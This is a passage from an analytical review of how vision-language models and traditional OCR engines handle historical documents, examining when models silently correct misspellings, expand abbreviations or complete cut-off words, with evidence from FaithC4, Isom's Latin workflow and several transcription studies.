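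Medieval Latin provides better evidence. Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, treats copying the text and expanding its abbreviations as separate tasks. A recognizer trained on English court hand drafts the text, and a language model corrects the draft against the image while keeping the abbreviations. A model then writes the words out in full. In the prompt for the correction step, Isom tells the model never to turn "q'd" into "quod" and never to abbreviate a word that the scribe spelled out.

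Expanding Latin is riskier than expanding "recd" because the missing letters often carry the grammar. "Will'm" can stand for "Willelmus" or "Willelmum", so whoever expands it decides whether William did something or had it done to him. Isom's system adds another ambiguity by using p' for both "per" ("through") and "pro" ("for"). Scribes usually distinguished the two by the stroke they added to the p, but p' doesn't preserve that difference, so the model that expands the text has to work out which word the scribe meant.

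Isom prints every stage of the transcription of a fifteenth-century case about stolen wine. The correcting model left most abbreviations alone, but in one passage it changed the recognizer's "p'd'cam" ("aforesaid") to "predictam", "h'end" to "habenda" and an ampersand to "et". Elsewhere in the case it kept "p'd'cam". Isom doesn't count these expansions. The word error rates for the four test cases, from 2% to 7%, apply to the final, fully expanded text. "Predictam" is correct there, so the rates don't reflect that the model expanded it too early.

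The final texts also contain plausible repairs of words the recognizer had garbled. At one point it read the defendant's surname, Hyotte, as "exyote", and the language model changed this to "ex post" ("afterwards"), which is valid Latin but removes the name. In another case, a dispute over one bullock became a dispute over goods.

Early expansions could also spread to traditional software. Isom trained the recognizer on transcripts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaving out lines where two runs of Claude differed noticeably or where both differed greatly from an older recognizer's reading. If Claude expanded an abbreviation the same way twice and changed little else in the line, the expansion could pass both checks. With enough such lines, the recognizer would learn to expand the abbreviation too.

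### Divided and cut-off words

A strictly diplomatic transcription keeps a line-end hyphen and the break after it. Joining the two halves makes the word searchable, usually without losing anything the reader needs, but sometimes it means choosing a spelling. Writers long used both "to-morrow" and "tomorrow", so when the word is split across two lines, nobody can be sure whether the hyphen belongs to the word or only marks the break. A model that prints "tomorrow" has chosen the modern spelling.

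There is little evidence about how models handle words at line ends, and none of the studies described here reports how often models change them. Isom's prompt forbids moving words across a line end "under ANY circumstances" and repeats the rule in several forms, which suggests that the model had been doing it. In the test on presidential letters, Gemini followed a similar instruction only some of the time. In the sample from the Slovene folk tales, one line ends partway through a word, at "Pra". Tesseract also gives "Pra", while ChatGPT-4 and olmOCR give "Pravo". The sample doesn't include the next line, so it's unclear whether these two models joined a divided word correctly or supplied the ending themselves.

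When the edge of a page is torn or cropped in the scan, the missing letters don't appear anywhere else. A diplomatic transcription prints what survives and marks the gap, and an editor who is confident of the word may supply the rest in brackets. Without the brackets, readers can't tell supplied letters from written ones. The guess will usually be right for an ordinary word, although "publ" could be "public" or "publick", but it may be little better than chance for a surname, since "Harri" could be Harris or Harrison.

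Guo and colleagues say that models both correct and complete text, and Machidon and Machidon found invented wording mainly where fragments were badly damaged or incomplete. Neither study looks separately at words cut off by the edge of a page. An archive could test whether models complete such words by cropping pages for which it already has reliable transcripts, so that the new edge cuts through some words. A model that transcribed the removed letters would be supplying them from context.

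## Misreading or overriding: why the correct word appears

When the edge of a page cuts off part of a word, a model can only supply the missing letters from context. The cause is harder to explain when a model writes "brother" even though every letter of "brohter" is clear. The model may have misread the word, getting too little information from the image about the middle letters and filling the gap with the most likely word. Or it may have overridden the image because the ordinary word was so much more likely than the one on the page. A sharper scan should prevent the misreading but might not prevent the override.

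### How expectation can outweigh clear letters

The probability that a vision-language model gives each token doesn't show how much comes from the image and how much from the language prior. Bayes' rule separates them. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) splits the joint probability of a text and an image into the probability of the text on its own and the probability of the image given the text. For two possible spellings, A and B, this gives:

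odds of A over B = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(image | A) / P(image | B)]

Suppose a writer has misspelled "received" as "recieved", and the image fits the misspelling 20 times better than the correct spelling. Suppose also that in the model's training text, "received" is 500 times as common as "recieved" in that kind of sentence. With these invented numbers, the odds of "received" are 500/20, or 25 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%. A model that always picks the most probable spelling will write "received".

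Evidence of 20 to 1 for "recieved" is strong, so writing "received" counts as an override. If a smudge reduced that evidence to 2 to 1, the odds would be 250 to 1 in favour of "received", and "misreading" would be the better word. If a very sharp scan gave evidence of 10,000 to 1 for "recieved", the model would copy the mistake. Misreading and overriding therefore differ in degree, and one model can do both.

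At odds of 25 to 1, "received" is probably correct if the prior suits the document. A prior learned mostly from modern text may not suit an old letter. If the writer misspelled the word one time in six, the right prior would favour "received" by only 5 to 1, and the final odds would favour "recieved" by 4 to 1.

A model doesn't calculate these two ratios separately, but researchers can estimate the prior by running the model without the image.

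### Dictionaries in older software

Traditional OCR engines have weighed letter shapes against word lists for decades. Ray Smith, in *Limits on the Application of Frequency-based Language Models to OCR*, explained in 2011 why they gave those lists limited weight. Smith, who developed Tesseract at Google, described an engine that picks the word with the lowest cost:

cost = −a × ln P(word) − b × (sum of ln P(shape) over the word's letters)

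Raising the weight on language, a, fixes some obvious errors but also causes more "hallucination of incorrect dictionary words". An early version of Tesseract read 8½" as "oven" because the less likely readings of each mark included a letter, and together those letters spelled a word.

Smith used word counts from Google Books to simulate how much a language model helps. When the shape recognizer got 2% of characters wrong, choosing words by frequency cut the word error rate from 8.4% to 4.5%. When the recognizer got only 0.2% wrong, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.84% to 0.65%, because the language model wrongly changed many words that the recognizer had read correctly. A rule never to change a word already in the dictionary brought that rate down to 0.26%. The rule stops "arid" from becoming "and", but it doesn't protect "sarvant", which is not in a modern dictionary and is one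 letter away from "servant".

Commercial software still offers these controls. ABBYY's *Working with dictionaries*, part of the manual for its FineReader Engine, describes how developers can set a weight for each dictionary. One option allows a word from outside the dictionary only if the engine found no dictionary alternative. The engine could then turn "brohter" into "brother" as silently as any newer model. With the older software, a project can turn the option off or remove the dictionary altogether, but a vision-language model has no separate dictionary to remove.

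### Planted errors on clean pages

Lee and colleagues built FaithC4, a July 2026 benchmark, by planting errors on clean pages, altering some of the words in three ways. It has 1,455 single-page documents in 9-point type: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean.

| Alteration | What changes | "standard" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | The order of the inner letters | sdanartd |
| Look-alike | Letters give way to similar shapes | stsndord |
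| Random | Letters give way to random ones | xkpmewqi |

Each version changed about 5% of the characters on a page, or 4–8% of the English words. The Chinese pages had no scrambled version. Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems: eight general vision-language models, five specialized for OCR, and the traditional engines Tesseract and docTR. The prompt for the general models asked for all the text and didn't mention mistakes.

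Thirteen of the 15 systems had a word error rate below 1.5% on the unaltered English pages. The table shows how many percentage points the alterations added.

| Type of system | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR | 0.12–0.17 | 0.45–0.72 | 0.11–0.20 |
| VLMs specialized for OCR | 0.61–3.42 | 0.84–2.48 | 0.10–0.76 |
| General VLMs | 0.13–6.90 | 0.23–6.77 | −0.01–3.21 |

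The ranges of accuracy loss overlap a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, lost no more accuracy than the traditional engines, while InternVL3.5-4B lost the most in every column. Most of the other general models lost between 0.6 and 3.4 points. Instructing two of the models not to correct anything reduced their losses but did not eliminate them.

Lee and colleagues report the same order in all three languages, with traditional OCR the most robust and general models the least. Their figures support this much better for English than for Chinese or Korean. On the Chinese pages, Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better with the alterations than without. On the Korean pages, random syllables reduced Tesseract's performance more than any other system's, although it already got 40% of ordinary Korean words wrong.

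### How often the models restored the original word

Any kind of error can lower accuracy, so Lee and colleagues also report each system's rate of rewriting, which is how often it returns the original word instead of the altered one on the page. On scrambled English words, olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialized for OCR, had the highest rate, at 58.6%.

The paper's text wrongly treats these figures as shares of all the altered words, as when it states that Qwen3.5-4B "rewrites 27.4% of perturbed words". They are shares of errors, because the categories for each system add up to 100% and don't include words that the system copied correctly. The paper gives the error rates separately, and olmOCR got only 4.81% of scrambled words wrong. Rewrites made up 58.6% of those errors, so olmOCR rewrote about 2.8% of scrambled words. The last column below applies the same calculation to other systems.

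| System | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that were rewrites | Scrambled words rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 5.54% | 35.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
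| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |

Even InternVL copied about 90% of the scrambled words exactly, but the rewrites are good evidence that language priors change words. Misreading shapes could turn "sdanartd" into "standard" only if several errors all happened to produce the right letter. Tesseract and docTR never made such a correction.

The rate in a real archive could be quite different. Old handwriting gives a model weaker evidence than 9-point print, which should make overriding more common. A writer's own misspellings also tend to be closer to the standard spelling than "sdanartd" is.

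Most of the added errors were in words that had not been scrambled. When some words on a page were scrambled, olmOCR's error rate on the intact words rose ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%, and Qwen3-VL-4B's rose sevenfold, from 0.40% to 2.93%. Tesseract's rose from 0.40% to 0.57%. An average English page had about 600 words, of which about 44 were scrambled. Qwen3-VL-4B would rewrite one scrambled word on about half of such pages, but it would make an average of about 14 extra errors on intact words on every page.

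Lee and colleagues suggest that rewriting altered words and making errors on the surrounding text share a mechanism, because models that do more of one tend to do more of the other. They classify only the errors on altered words, so it's unclear what kinds of errors the models made elsewhere. Those errors may arise because once a model has written "sdanartd", that string becomes part of the context for every later token, and the model has had little training on text that contains such strings. Whatever the cause, the rise in a model's error rate is a poor measure of how often it corrects spelling.

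### Inside one model

To find out how rewriting happens, Lee and colleagues examined the internal processing of Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers. They picked one word at random from each of 500 English pages, highlighted it in yellow and asked the model to reply with that word only. They did this with the word intact and with each kind of alteration. The results for scrambling cover 409 words.

They measured the model's attention to the highlighted word, which is the weight it gives that part of the image when producing its first token. They also compared the model's internal representations of the altered and intact words. Each representation is a long list of numbers, and a similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction.

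Scrambled words got more attention than intact ones in most of the layers measured, with 2.14 times as much in layer 4 and 1.93 times as much in layer 32. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the change and rewrites the word anyway. But the averages include all the scrambled words, and the model copied 69% of those exactly. The averages therefore show that scrambling affects attention in general, but not that the model paid extra attention to the few words it rewrote.

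The representations of altered and intact words were almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. By the last layer, their similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random letters. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases, 6.0% of the look-alike cases and none of the random ones.

Lee and colleagues then divided the 409 scrambled words into four equal groups by how far the representation had moved. The model rewrote 20 words, of which 19 were in the group where the representation had moved least and one was in the next group. The paper gives the first group's rewriting rate as 4.66%, but that figure is 19 divided by all 409 words. The group has only about 102 words, so its rate is about 19%, and the pattern is stronger than the paper reports.

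Lee and colleagues infer that a model rewrites a word when the alteration barely changes its representation. This inference may be circular, because they measured the representation in the last layer, just before the model chooses its first token. If the model is about to answer "problem" for both the original and the altered word, the two representations should be similar whatever the reason for the answer. A better test would be to change the representation directly and see whether the answer changes.

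The model rewrote short scrambled words most often. It rewrote 8–10% of those with four to six letters, 2 of the 63 with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. But 20 rewrites are too few to show at what length the rewriting stops. Even if the model rewrote 1% of long words, a sample of 138 would contain no rewrites about one time in four.

The probe covers only one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and uses a different task from ordinary transcription. The model got 31% of the scrambled words wrong when it had to name the highlighted word, compared with 4% when it transcribed whole pages. Sometimes it named another prominent word from the page, such as "innovation" for "Leonardo". It also gave an unrelated answer for 2.8% of the intact words, so some of its errors probably came from failing to find the highlight.

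Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, provide more direct evidence of overriding. They edited photographs so that a "MOTEL" sign read "MMOTEL" and a "PULL" sign read "PULLa", and models still answered with the ordinary words. When a model got a text wrong, they compared the probabilities each layer gave to the printed token and to the wrong one. Some middle layers were more likely to favour the printed token. At least in those cases, information about the real letters had reached the middle of the network before later layers outweighed it.

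They also found that layers with more attention on the text in the picture were less likely to favour the wrong token. Mixing the representation from the most attentive layer into the last one improved results by about 4% on their benchmark of 1,730 examples, many of them numbers or incomplete words. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation, though the small gain implies that most of the errors remained. In the Qwen probe, attention was also about a quarter lower in the group with nearly all the rewrites than in the group whose representations had moved most. Lee and colleagues treat this difference as slight.

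### Text with no correct word behind it

Several studies have tested models on strings that no spelling correction could repair. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page image into as few as 64 tokens. The model returned "already" for "ayreadl", an ordinary spelling correction. For "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated", it returned "expected", a real word but the wrong one.

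They then replaced whole documents with random letters. The table gives the precision of several systems on ordinary text and on the random version, both rendered as clean images.

| System | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, fewest image tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, more | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, most | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
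| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 (traditional) | 94.4% | 89.5% |

The three DeepSeek-OCR rows fit the account based on Bayes' rule. Fewer image tokens mean weaker visual evidence, so the model depends more on its language prior and its performance drops more when that prior is useless. Replacing some words with absurd ones, such as "breadboxed" for "published", had a similar effect, lowering scores by 11.3 points with the fewest image tokens and only 0.6 with the most.

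PaddleOCR's score shows that the random letters were legible. But a model that returns "u'qtippy" for "qUtjpy" has misread the letters, not overridden them with a familiar word. It apparently needs familiar sequences to read well. Liang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy at high compression comes from "linguistic hallucination", because a correct reading of an ordinary word is still correct when a language prior helps produce it.

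Random strings also occur in real documents. Lee and colleagues had systems extract ten-character product codes from 150 business documents. Several models that read the page images directly had a median score of 68.6 out of 100. When OCR software first transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked out the codes, the median was 93.5. This comparison is biased towards the two-step method, because Claude is much stronger than the small models that did both jobs.

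Karamolegkou and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of this kind, using scrambled Ancient Greek and also Arabic. In the most extreme version, they shuffled all the letters of a sentence among its words and kept only the word lengths. The table shows the median rise in character error rate, in percentage points.

| System | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | 6.1 | 5.7 |
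| LightOnOCR-1B | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 42.5 | 26.2 |

The gap between the two kinds of software is therefore not limited to Greek. Shuffling whole words did far less damage, at most 0.6 points in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic. The models seem to depend much more on familiar sequences of letters than of words.

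Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that these results fit two explanations. The models may be changing strange words into likelier ones, or they may find unfamiliar sequences harder to read. The most extreme test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a sentence of shuffled letters leaves no original words for a model to restore. FaithC4 is better evidence for overriding, because difficulty reading an unfamiliar sequence is unlikely to make a model return exactly "standard" for "sdanartd".

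The same study compared errors on real scans of printed editions. In Arabic, 44.5% of the vision-language models' misreadings that changed a word's letters were real words, against 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken. In Greek, the figures were 27.2%, 21.2% and 17.1%. This supports the claim that newer models' errors look more plausible, but older engines also produce many plausible errors.

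### Measuring what the image adds

Karamolegkou and colleagues also measured how much each token in a transcript depended on the image. They ran a model over its own transcript twice, once with the page image and once without, and compared the probabilities:

image gain = log P(token | image, prompt) − log P(token | prompt)

Both probabilities also take the earlier tokens into account. In the toy case, if "received" and "recieved" are the only options, the prior alone gives "received" a probability of 99.8%. Adding the image lowers this to 96%, so the image gain of "received" is slightly below zero. If a very sharp scan led the model to write "recieved", the gain of that spelling would be about 6, using natural logarithms. A low gain on a wrongly transcribed word therefore suggests that the prior produced it.

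A low gain is not suspicious by itself. After "my bro", the token "ther" is easy to predict with or without the image, and it is usually correct. The researchers therefore compared errors where the model had written a different word with minor slips, such as a wrong accent on the right letter. They could do this for three models.

| Model | Greek, minor slip | Greek, different word | Arabic, minor slip | Arabic, different word |
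|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

In Greek, olmOCR's wrong words depended very little on the image, which made a token only about 1.2 times as likely (a gain of 0.17). Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words depended on the image more than its minor slips did, which suggests that it had misread something on the page. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. In Arabic, all three models had lower gains for wrong words, but Karamolegkou and colleagues don't draw a conclusion from these medians and treat the sign of overriding as a finding about Greek.

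Similar errors in two transcripts can therefore have different causes. But these errors are not spelling corrections, because the scans came from printed scholarly editions, which contain few misspellings to correct. Nobody has yet reported the image gain of words like those that models restored in FaithC4, although the calculation would be the same.

If language priors cause many of the errors, reducing their influence should help. A method called M3ID does this while the model is generating text. It takes the model's score for each possible token, adds extra weight to it and subtracts the score that the token would get without the image:

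adjusted score = (1 + w) × score with image − w × score without image

In the toy case, this means counting part of the visual evidence again. At w = 0.5, the highest setting in the study, the odds of "received" fall from 25:1 to about 5.6:1, so the model would still correct the spelling. It would copy "recieved" only if w were above about 1.07.

On the real scans, M3ID lowered the median character error rate of the two Qwen3-VL models in Greek, by 1.1 points for the smaller and 1.7 for the larger. In Arabic it raised their error rates by 7.8 and 2.9 points, perhaps because the language prior was preventing more errors than it caused. Both models appear to read the Arabic pages less accurately than the Greek ones, and Smith argued in 2011 that language models help most where shape recognition is weak, citing Arabic as one example. This explanation doesn't account for the results of VCD, a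 similar method that subtracts the scores the model gives for a noisy copy of the image. VCD lowered both models' error rates in Arabic and made no significant difference in Greek.

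## Whether verbatim instructions or stronger models prevent it

Methods such as M3ID change how a model picks its tokens, so only someone who runs the model can use them. An archive that sends its pages to a commercial service can usually change only the prompt and the model, but changing either can help. On clean print, one recent model restored none of the scrambled words, even without an instruction to leave them alone. On old handwriting, the best models still correct some spellings they are instructed to keep.

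### How the prompts differ

Researchers have worded the instruction in different ways. *CHURRO* (2025), which introduces an open model for reading historical documents, uses a prompt that specifically tells the model not to replace the long s or the Cyrillic "а". The developers added these two characters to the prompt after noticing that most vision-language models changed such characters to modern English ones.

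| Test | What the prompt tells the model about the page | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FaithC4, ordinary prompt | Nothing | All the text and nothing else |
| FaithC4, added clause | It may have typos, scrambled words or random letters | Everything exactly as it appears, with no words corrected |
| Russian books, short prompt | It comes from an eighteenth-century Russian book | The original Old Russian spelling |
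| Russian books, long Russian prompt | The book's title and date, the letters in use at the time and some that were not | The original spelling, punctuation and capitals |
| Uruguayan files | It was typed during the dictatorship | The original spelling, accents and abbreviations, with no invented text |
| Documents in many languages (CHURRO) | It is historical | No modernizing or standardizing |
| English handwriting, Gemini 3 Pro | It is historical and handwritten | A character-by-character copy that keeps spelling errors, capitals and punctuation |

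Only two of these prompts, the one with FaithC4's added clause and the one for English handwriting, include an explicit instruction to keep the writer's mistakes. The Uruguayan prompt includes an instruction to preserve spelling, but its only ban on correcting anything is in a phrase about abbreviations.

FaithC4 is also the only one of these tests that ran the same pages with and without the instruction to keep the original spelling. The others report only runs with it, so their results show how much correction remains but not how much the instruction prevented.

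### The same pages with and without the instruction

Lee and colleagues tested the added clause on two small models, using the English pages they had planted errors in. The table shows the word error rate on unaltered pages and how many percentage points each kind of alteration added to it.

| Model and prompt | Unaltered pages | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary | 0.29% | +2.04 | +2.05 | +1.69 |
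| Qwen3-VL-4B, "do not correct" | 0.66% | +1.07 | +1.33 | +1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary | 0.25% | +1.48 | +1.63 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, "do not correct" | 0.34% | +1.04 | +1.10 | +0.50 |

The clause cut the extra errors by 30–48%, but the models also made more errors on unaltered pages with it, so total errors fell by less. Qwen3-VL-4B's total error rate fell by about a quarter on scrambled pages, from 2.33% to 1.73%, and by about a tenth on pages with random letters, from 1.98% to 1.79%.

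These figures include all errors, not just restored words. The clause reduced the extra errors from random letters by about a third, even though a string such as "xkpmewqi" has no recognizable word to restore, so some of the benefit must come from more careful reading in general. Most of the extra errors in the main FaithC4 test were in unaltered words. The clause might have reduced rewriting by much more than a third, or by much less. To find out, Lee and colleagues would have to count the restored words again with the clause in place.

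The wording also suits the test unusually well, because it warns of scrambled words and random letters, the same kinds of errors the researchers had planted. An archivist can warn a model about misspellings in general but usually doesn't know which kinds a writer made.

The instruction may not have caused the increase in errors on unaltered pages. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the increase is about two more wrong words on a 600-word page, which would matter to an archive whose documents contain few misspellings. But when Lee and colleagues kept the clause and switched on the model's reasoning mode, its error rate on unaltered pages returned to 0.29%. The model produced no reasoning in that mode, so something else must have made the difference, perhaps a few pages that went badly in one run. Results also varied between experiments. With the ordinary prompt, scrambling added 3.31 points to this model's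 error rate in the main test but only 2.04 in this experiment, a larger difference than the clause made.

### Describing the period

In Levchenko's tests on Russian books, a longer English prompt added the book's title, year and place of publication, and listed the old letters to preserve. A Russian version also placed the book between the reforms of 1708–1710 and 1918, explained what each old letter was, and stated that Church Slavonic letters such as ѡ and ѧ were absent from books of this period.

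The Russian prompt significantly reduced the error rates of several models, including Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Character error rates fell by up to two percentage points and word error rates by up to three. The prompt made less difference to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The longer English prompt sometimes made results worse. Levchenko concludes that the language of the prompt matters, but the Russian prompt also contained more information about the period. Testing a full English translation of the Russian prompt would show whether the language or the information helped.

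The Russian prompt helped most clearly in preserving the period's own letters. Levchenko reports that such an improvement would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, though that figure doesn't measure how many letters the prompt saved. Archaic insertions also fell. A drop that large would arise by chance about one time in five, but the inserted letters were rare to begin with, so the test may have been too small to detect a real improvement.

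Even if the reduction is real, some models still inserted letters that the prompt had explicitly ruled out. Levchenko suggests that models are worse at omitting a letter they would predict than at keeping one that is on the page. A list of period letters takes little effort to write, though, and seems worth including for any script where an archivist knows which letters to expect.

### Instructions in the Uruguayan study

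Gardella and colleagues gave the same prompt to every model that accepted free-form instructions and left the others' built-in prompts unchanged. They tested 18 systems on 175 pages from a microfilm archive of more than three million. The table gives results for some of these systems.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning on | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
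| Qwen 3.6, reasoning off | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% |
| Surya | VLM specialized for OCR | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

The means are much higher than the medians because, on a few pages, a model left out large parts of the text or repeated itself.

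Qwen 3.6 with reasoning on, the system with the lowest median error rate, changed "avejas" to "abejas" but left "permamentes" alone. It had been told to preserve spelling, so the instruction didn't prevent every correction. The instruction may have prevented others, perhaps including "permamentes", but we can't tell without a run that omits it.

The prompt also told models to write "[ilegible]" for text they couldn't read and not to invent anything, and these instructions failed more visibly. On one badly damaged area with no readable text, most of the models that Gardella and colleagues show wrote plausible words anyway, and different models wrote different words. Some also added names to lists of people, even where the typing was clear. An instruction to admit uncertainty is little use if the model doesn't detect that it is uncertain. Instructions to preserve spelling may fail for a similar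 reason, because a model that reads "avejas" as "abejas" from the start has no misspelling to preserve.

The same problem can persist after a person points out the mistake. In *Gemini as Transcriber?*, a Taylor and Fillmore editor describes telling Gemini that a writer had written one word over another and what the word was. Gemini wrongly disputed both points.

Gardella and colleagues tested only models they could run on their own computers, because the wider archive contains sensitive personal information. That excluded hosted models such as Gemini and Claude. Archives with similar restrictions can't adopt a stronger hosted model, however faithful its transcriptions are, though they can replace the models they run themselves as better ones come out.

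### Larger models and longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues compared different sizes of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL on the English pages, using the ordinary prompt. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The last column shows the average of the points added by scrambled, look-alike and random alterations.

| Model | Size | WER, unaltered pages | Average points added |
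|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 0.39% | 1.63 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 0.42% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 0.25% | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 0.14% | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 0.17% | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B | 0.58% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B | 0.29% | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B | 0.17% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30B | 0.21% | 1.38 |

Larger models read ordinary text better, but the alterations reduced the accuracy of the 2B models least. On scrambled pages, the 2B version of Qwen3.5 had a lower total error rate than the 27B version (1.39% against 1.61%). Qwen3.5 hardly changed beyond 4B, while Qwen3-VL improved at 8B but not beyond that.

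Lee and colleagues suggest that two effects compete as a model grows, since it may recognize the letters more accurately but also favors likely text more strongly. In terms of Bayes' rule, both ratios increase, and the result depends on which increases faster. This comparison also counts all errors together, so it can't show whether the larger models restored more words.

Given a prompt that didn't mention mistakes, Gemini 3 Flash got about 120 of roughly 20,000 scrambled words wrong, but none of those errors restored the original word. Its true rate of restoring such words is probably below one in 6,000. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, restored only about 11 of a similar number of scrambled words, although it made nearly six times as many errors on them overall.

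A vision-language model can therefore copy misspellings about as faithfully as Tesseract does, at least in clean English print. Google doesn't publish enough about Gemini's training to explain why. The rewriting figures cover only English. On the Korean pages, the alterations raised Gemini 3 Flash's error rate by 1.3 to 2.1 points, compared with at most 0.23 in English.

Having a model reason longer before it answers doesn't reliably help. In the FaithC4 test of reasoning, Qwen3-VL-4B produced no reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B left the space for it empty. Lee and colleagues conclude that these models treat reading text as a direct perception task, but the test doesn't show what would happen if a model did reason about a spelling. On the Uruguayan files, reasoning slightly lowered Qwen 3.6's median character error rate but raised its mean.

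In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all transcribed handwriting best with reasoning at its lowest setting, where scores were up to 75% better. He compares this to Gemini's reading of a trick picture of a clock. Gemini usually worked out the right time within seconds, but reached a wrong answer if it kept reasoning. More reasoning could also give a model more chances to treat an odd spelling such as "Mooss" as a mistake, but this is a guess because Humphries measured only overall accuracy.

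The lowest setting is available only to people who connect to the model through their own software, not in AI Studio, Google's free website for developers. Someone who pastes a letter into the ordinary Gemini app may therefore get a less accurate transcript than these tests suggest.

### Gemini 3 Pro on handwriting

Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy ran Gemini 3 Pro ten times on each of the 50 English pages from their 2024 study, about 10,000 words in all. The modified score now leaves out capitals, punctuation, formatting and illegible text. Unlike the 2024 version, it counts a corrected misspelling as an error. The table includes later models scored on the same pages.

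| Model | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 7.47% | 9.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.30% | 5.59% | 0.85% | 1.91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.99% | 6.92% | 1.28% | 2.58% |

The modified word error rate counts both spelling corrections and misread words, so it sets an upper limit on the number of corrections. For Gemini 3 Pro the limit is about 133 words in 10,000, which is fewer than three a page. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 it is 988 in 10,000. The true number for either model could be far lower. Still, this is fairly good evidence that stronger models leave less room for silent correction.

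Newer models don't always do better, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, on every measure, although the settings weren't identical, which may explain some of the difference. Google has since withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, so an archive that had chosen it for its accuracy would have had to switch models and test again.

Humphries classified Gemini 3 Pro's errors and found that 61% of them replaced what was on the page with something statistically more likely, even though the prompt asked the model to retain the original spelling, capitalization and punctuation. Names and numbers, which are hard to predict, made up only 6% of the errors. The 61% includes changes to capitalization and punctuation as well as spelling, so it doesn't measure spelling correction alone.

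He also writes that Gemini avoids correcting old spelling and capitals 99% of the time, but he doesn't say what the 99% is a share of. If 100 of the 10,000 words were misspelled and the model corrected every one, it would still have left 99% of the words alone. A useful figure would be the share of unusually spelled words that the model left unchanged.

Cohen tested the same model more informally in his newsletter, Humane Ingenuity. He gave Gemini a letter that George Boole wrote from Cork in 1850, which Cohen had long used as a quick test of AI models. He called the result perfect, but alix-tz pointed out that Gemini had misread "occasionally", which Boole split across two lines, and added a word to make up for it.

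The wider objection is that Cohen drew a general conclusion from three documents, all in English and from well-known correspondences. Some of the text may have been in the model's training data. For example, the archive in Cork that holds the Boole letter quotes from it online. A model trained on a faithful edition of a letter might recall the writer's misspellings and so appear to preserve them, while one trained on a tidied edition might reproduce the editor's corrections.

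Humphries's test avoids some of these problems, though alix-tz had not yet read his post when she wrote this. He and Leddy scored 50 pages against a reference, which makes overlooked errors much less likely. They also tried to choose documents that weren't in the training data, though they concede they can't be sure. But their pages are all in English and from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so the objection about language applies to them too. One reader replied to Humphries that Gemini did extraordinarily well with clear French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese handwriting, and that the real difficulty was handwriting that is hard to read.

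### Errors that several models share

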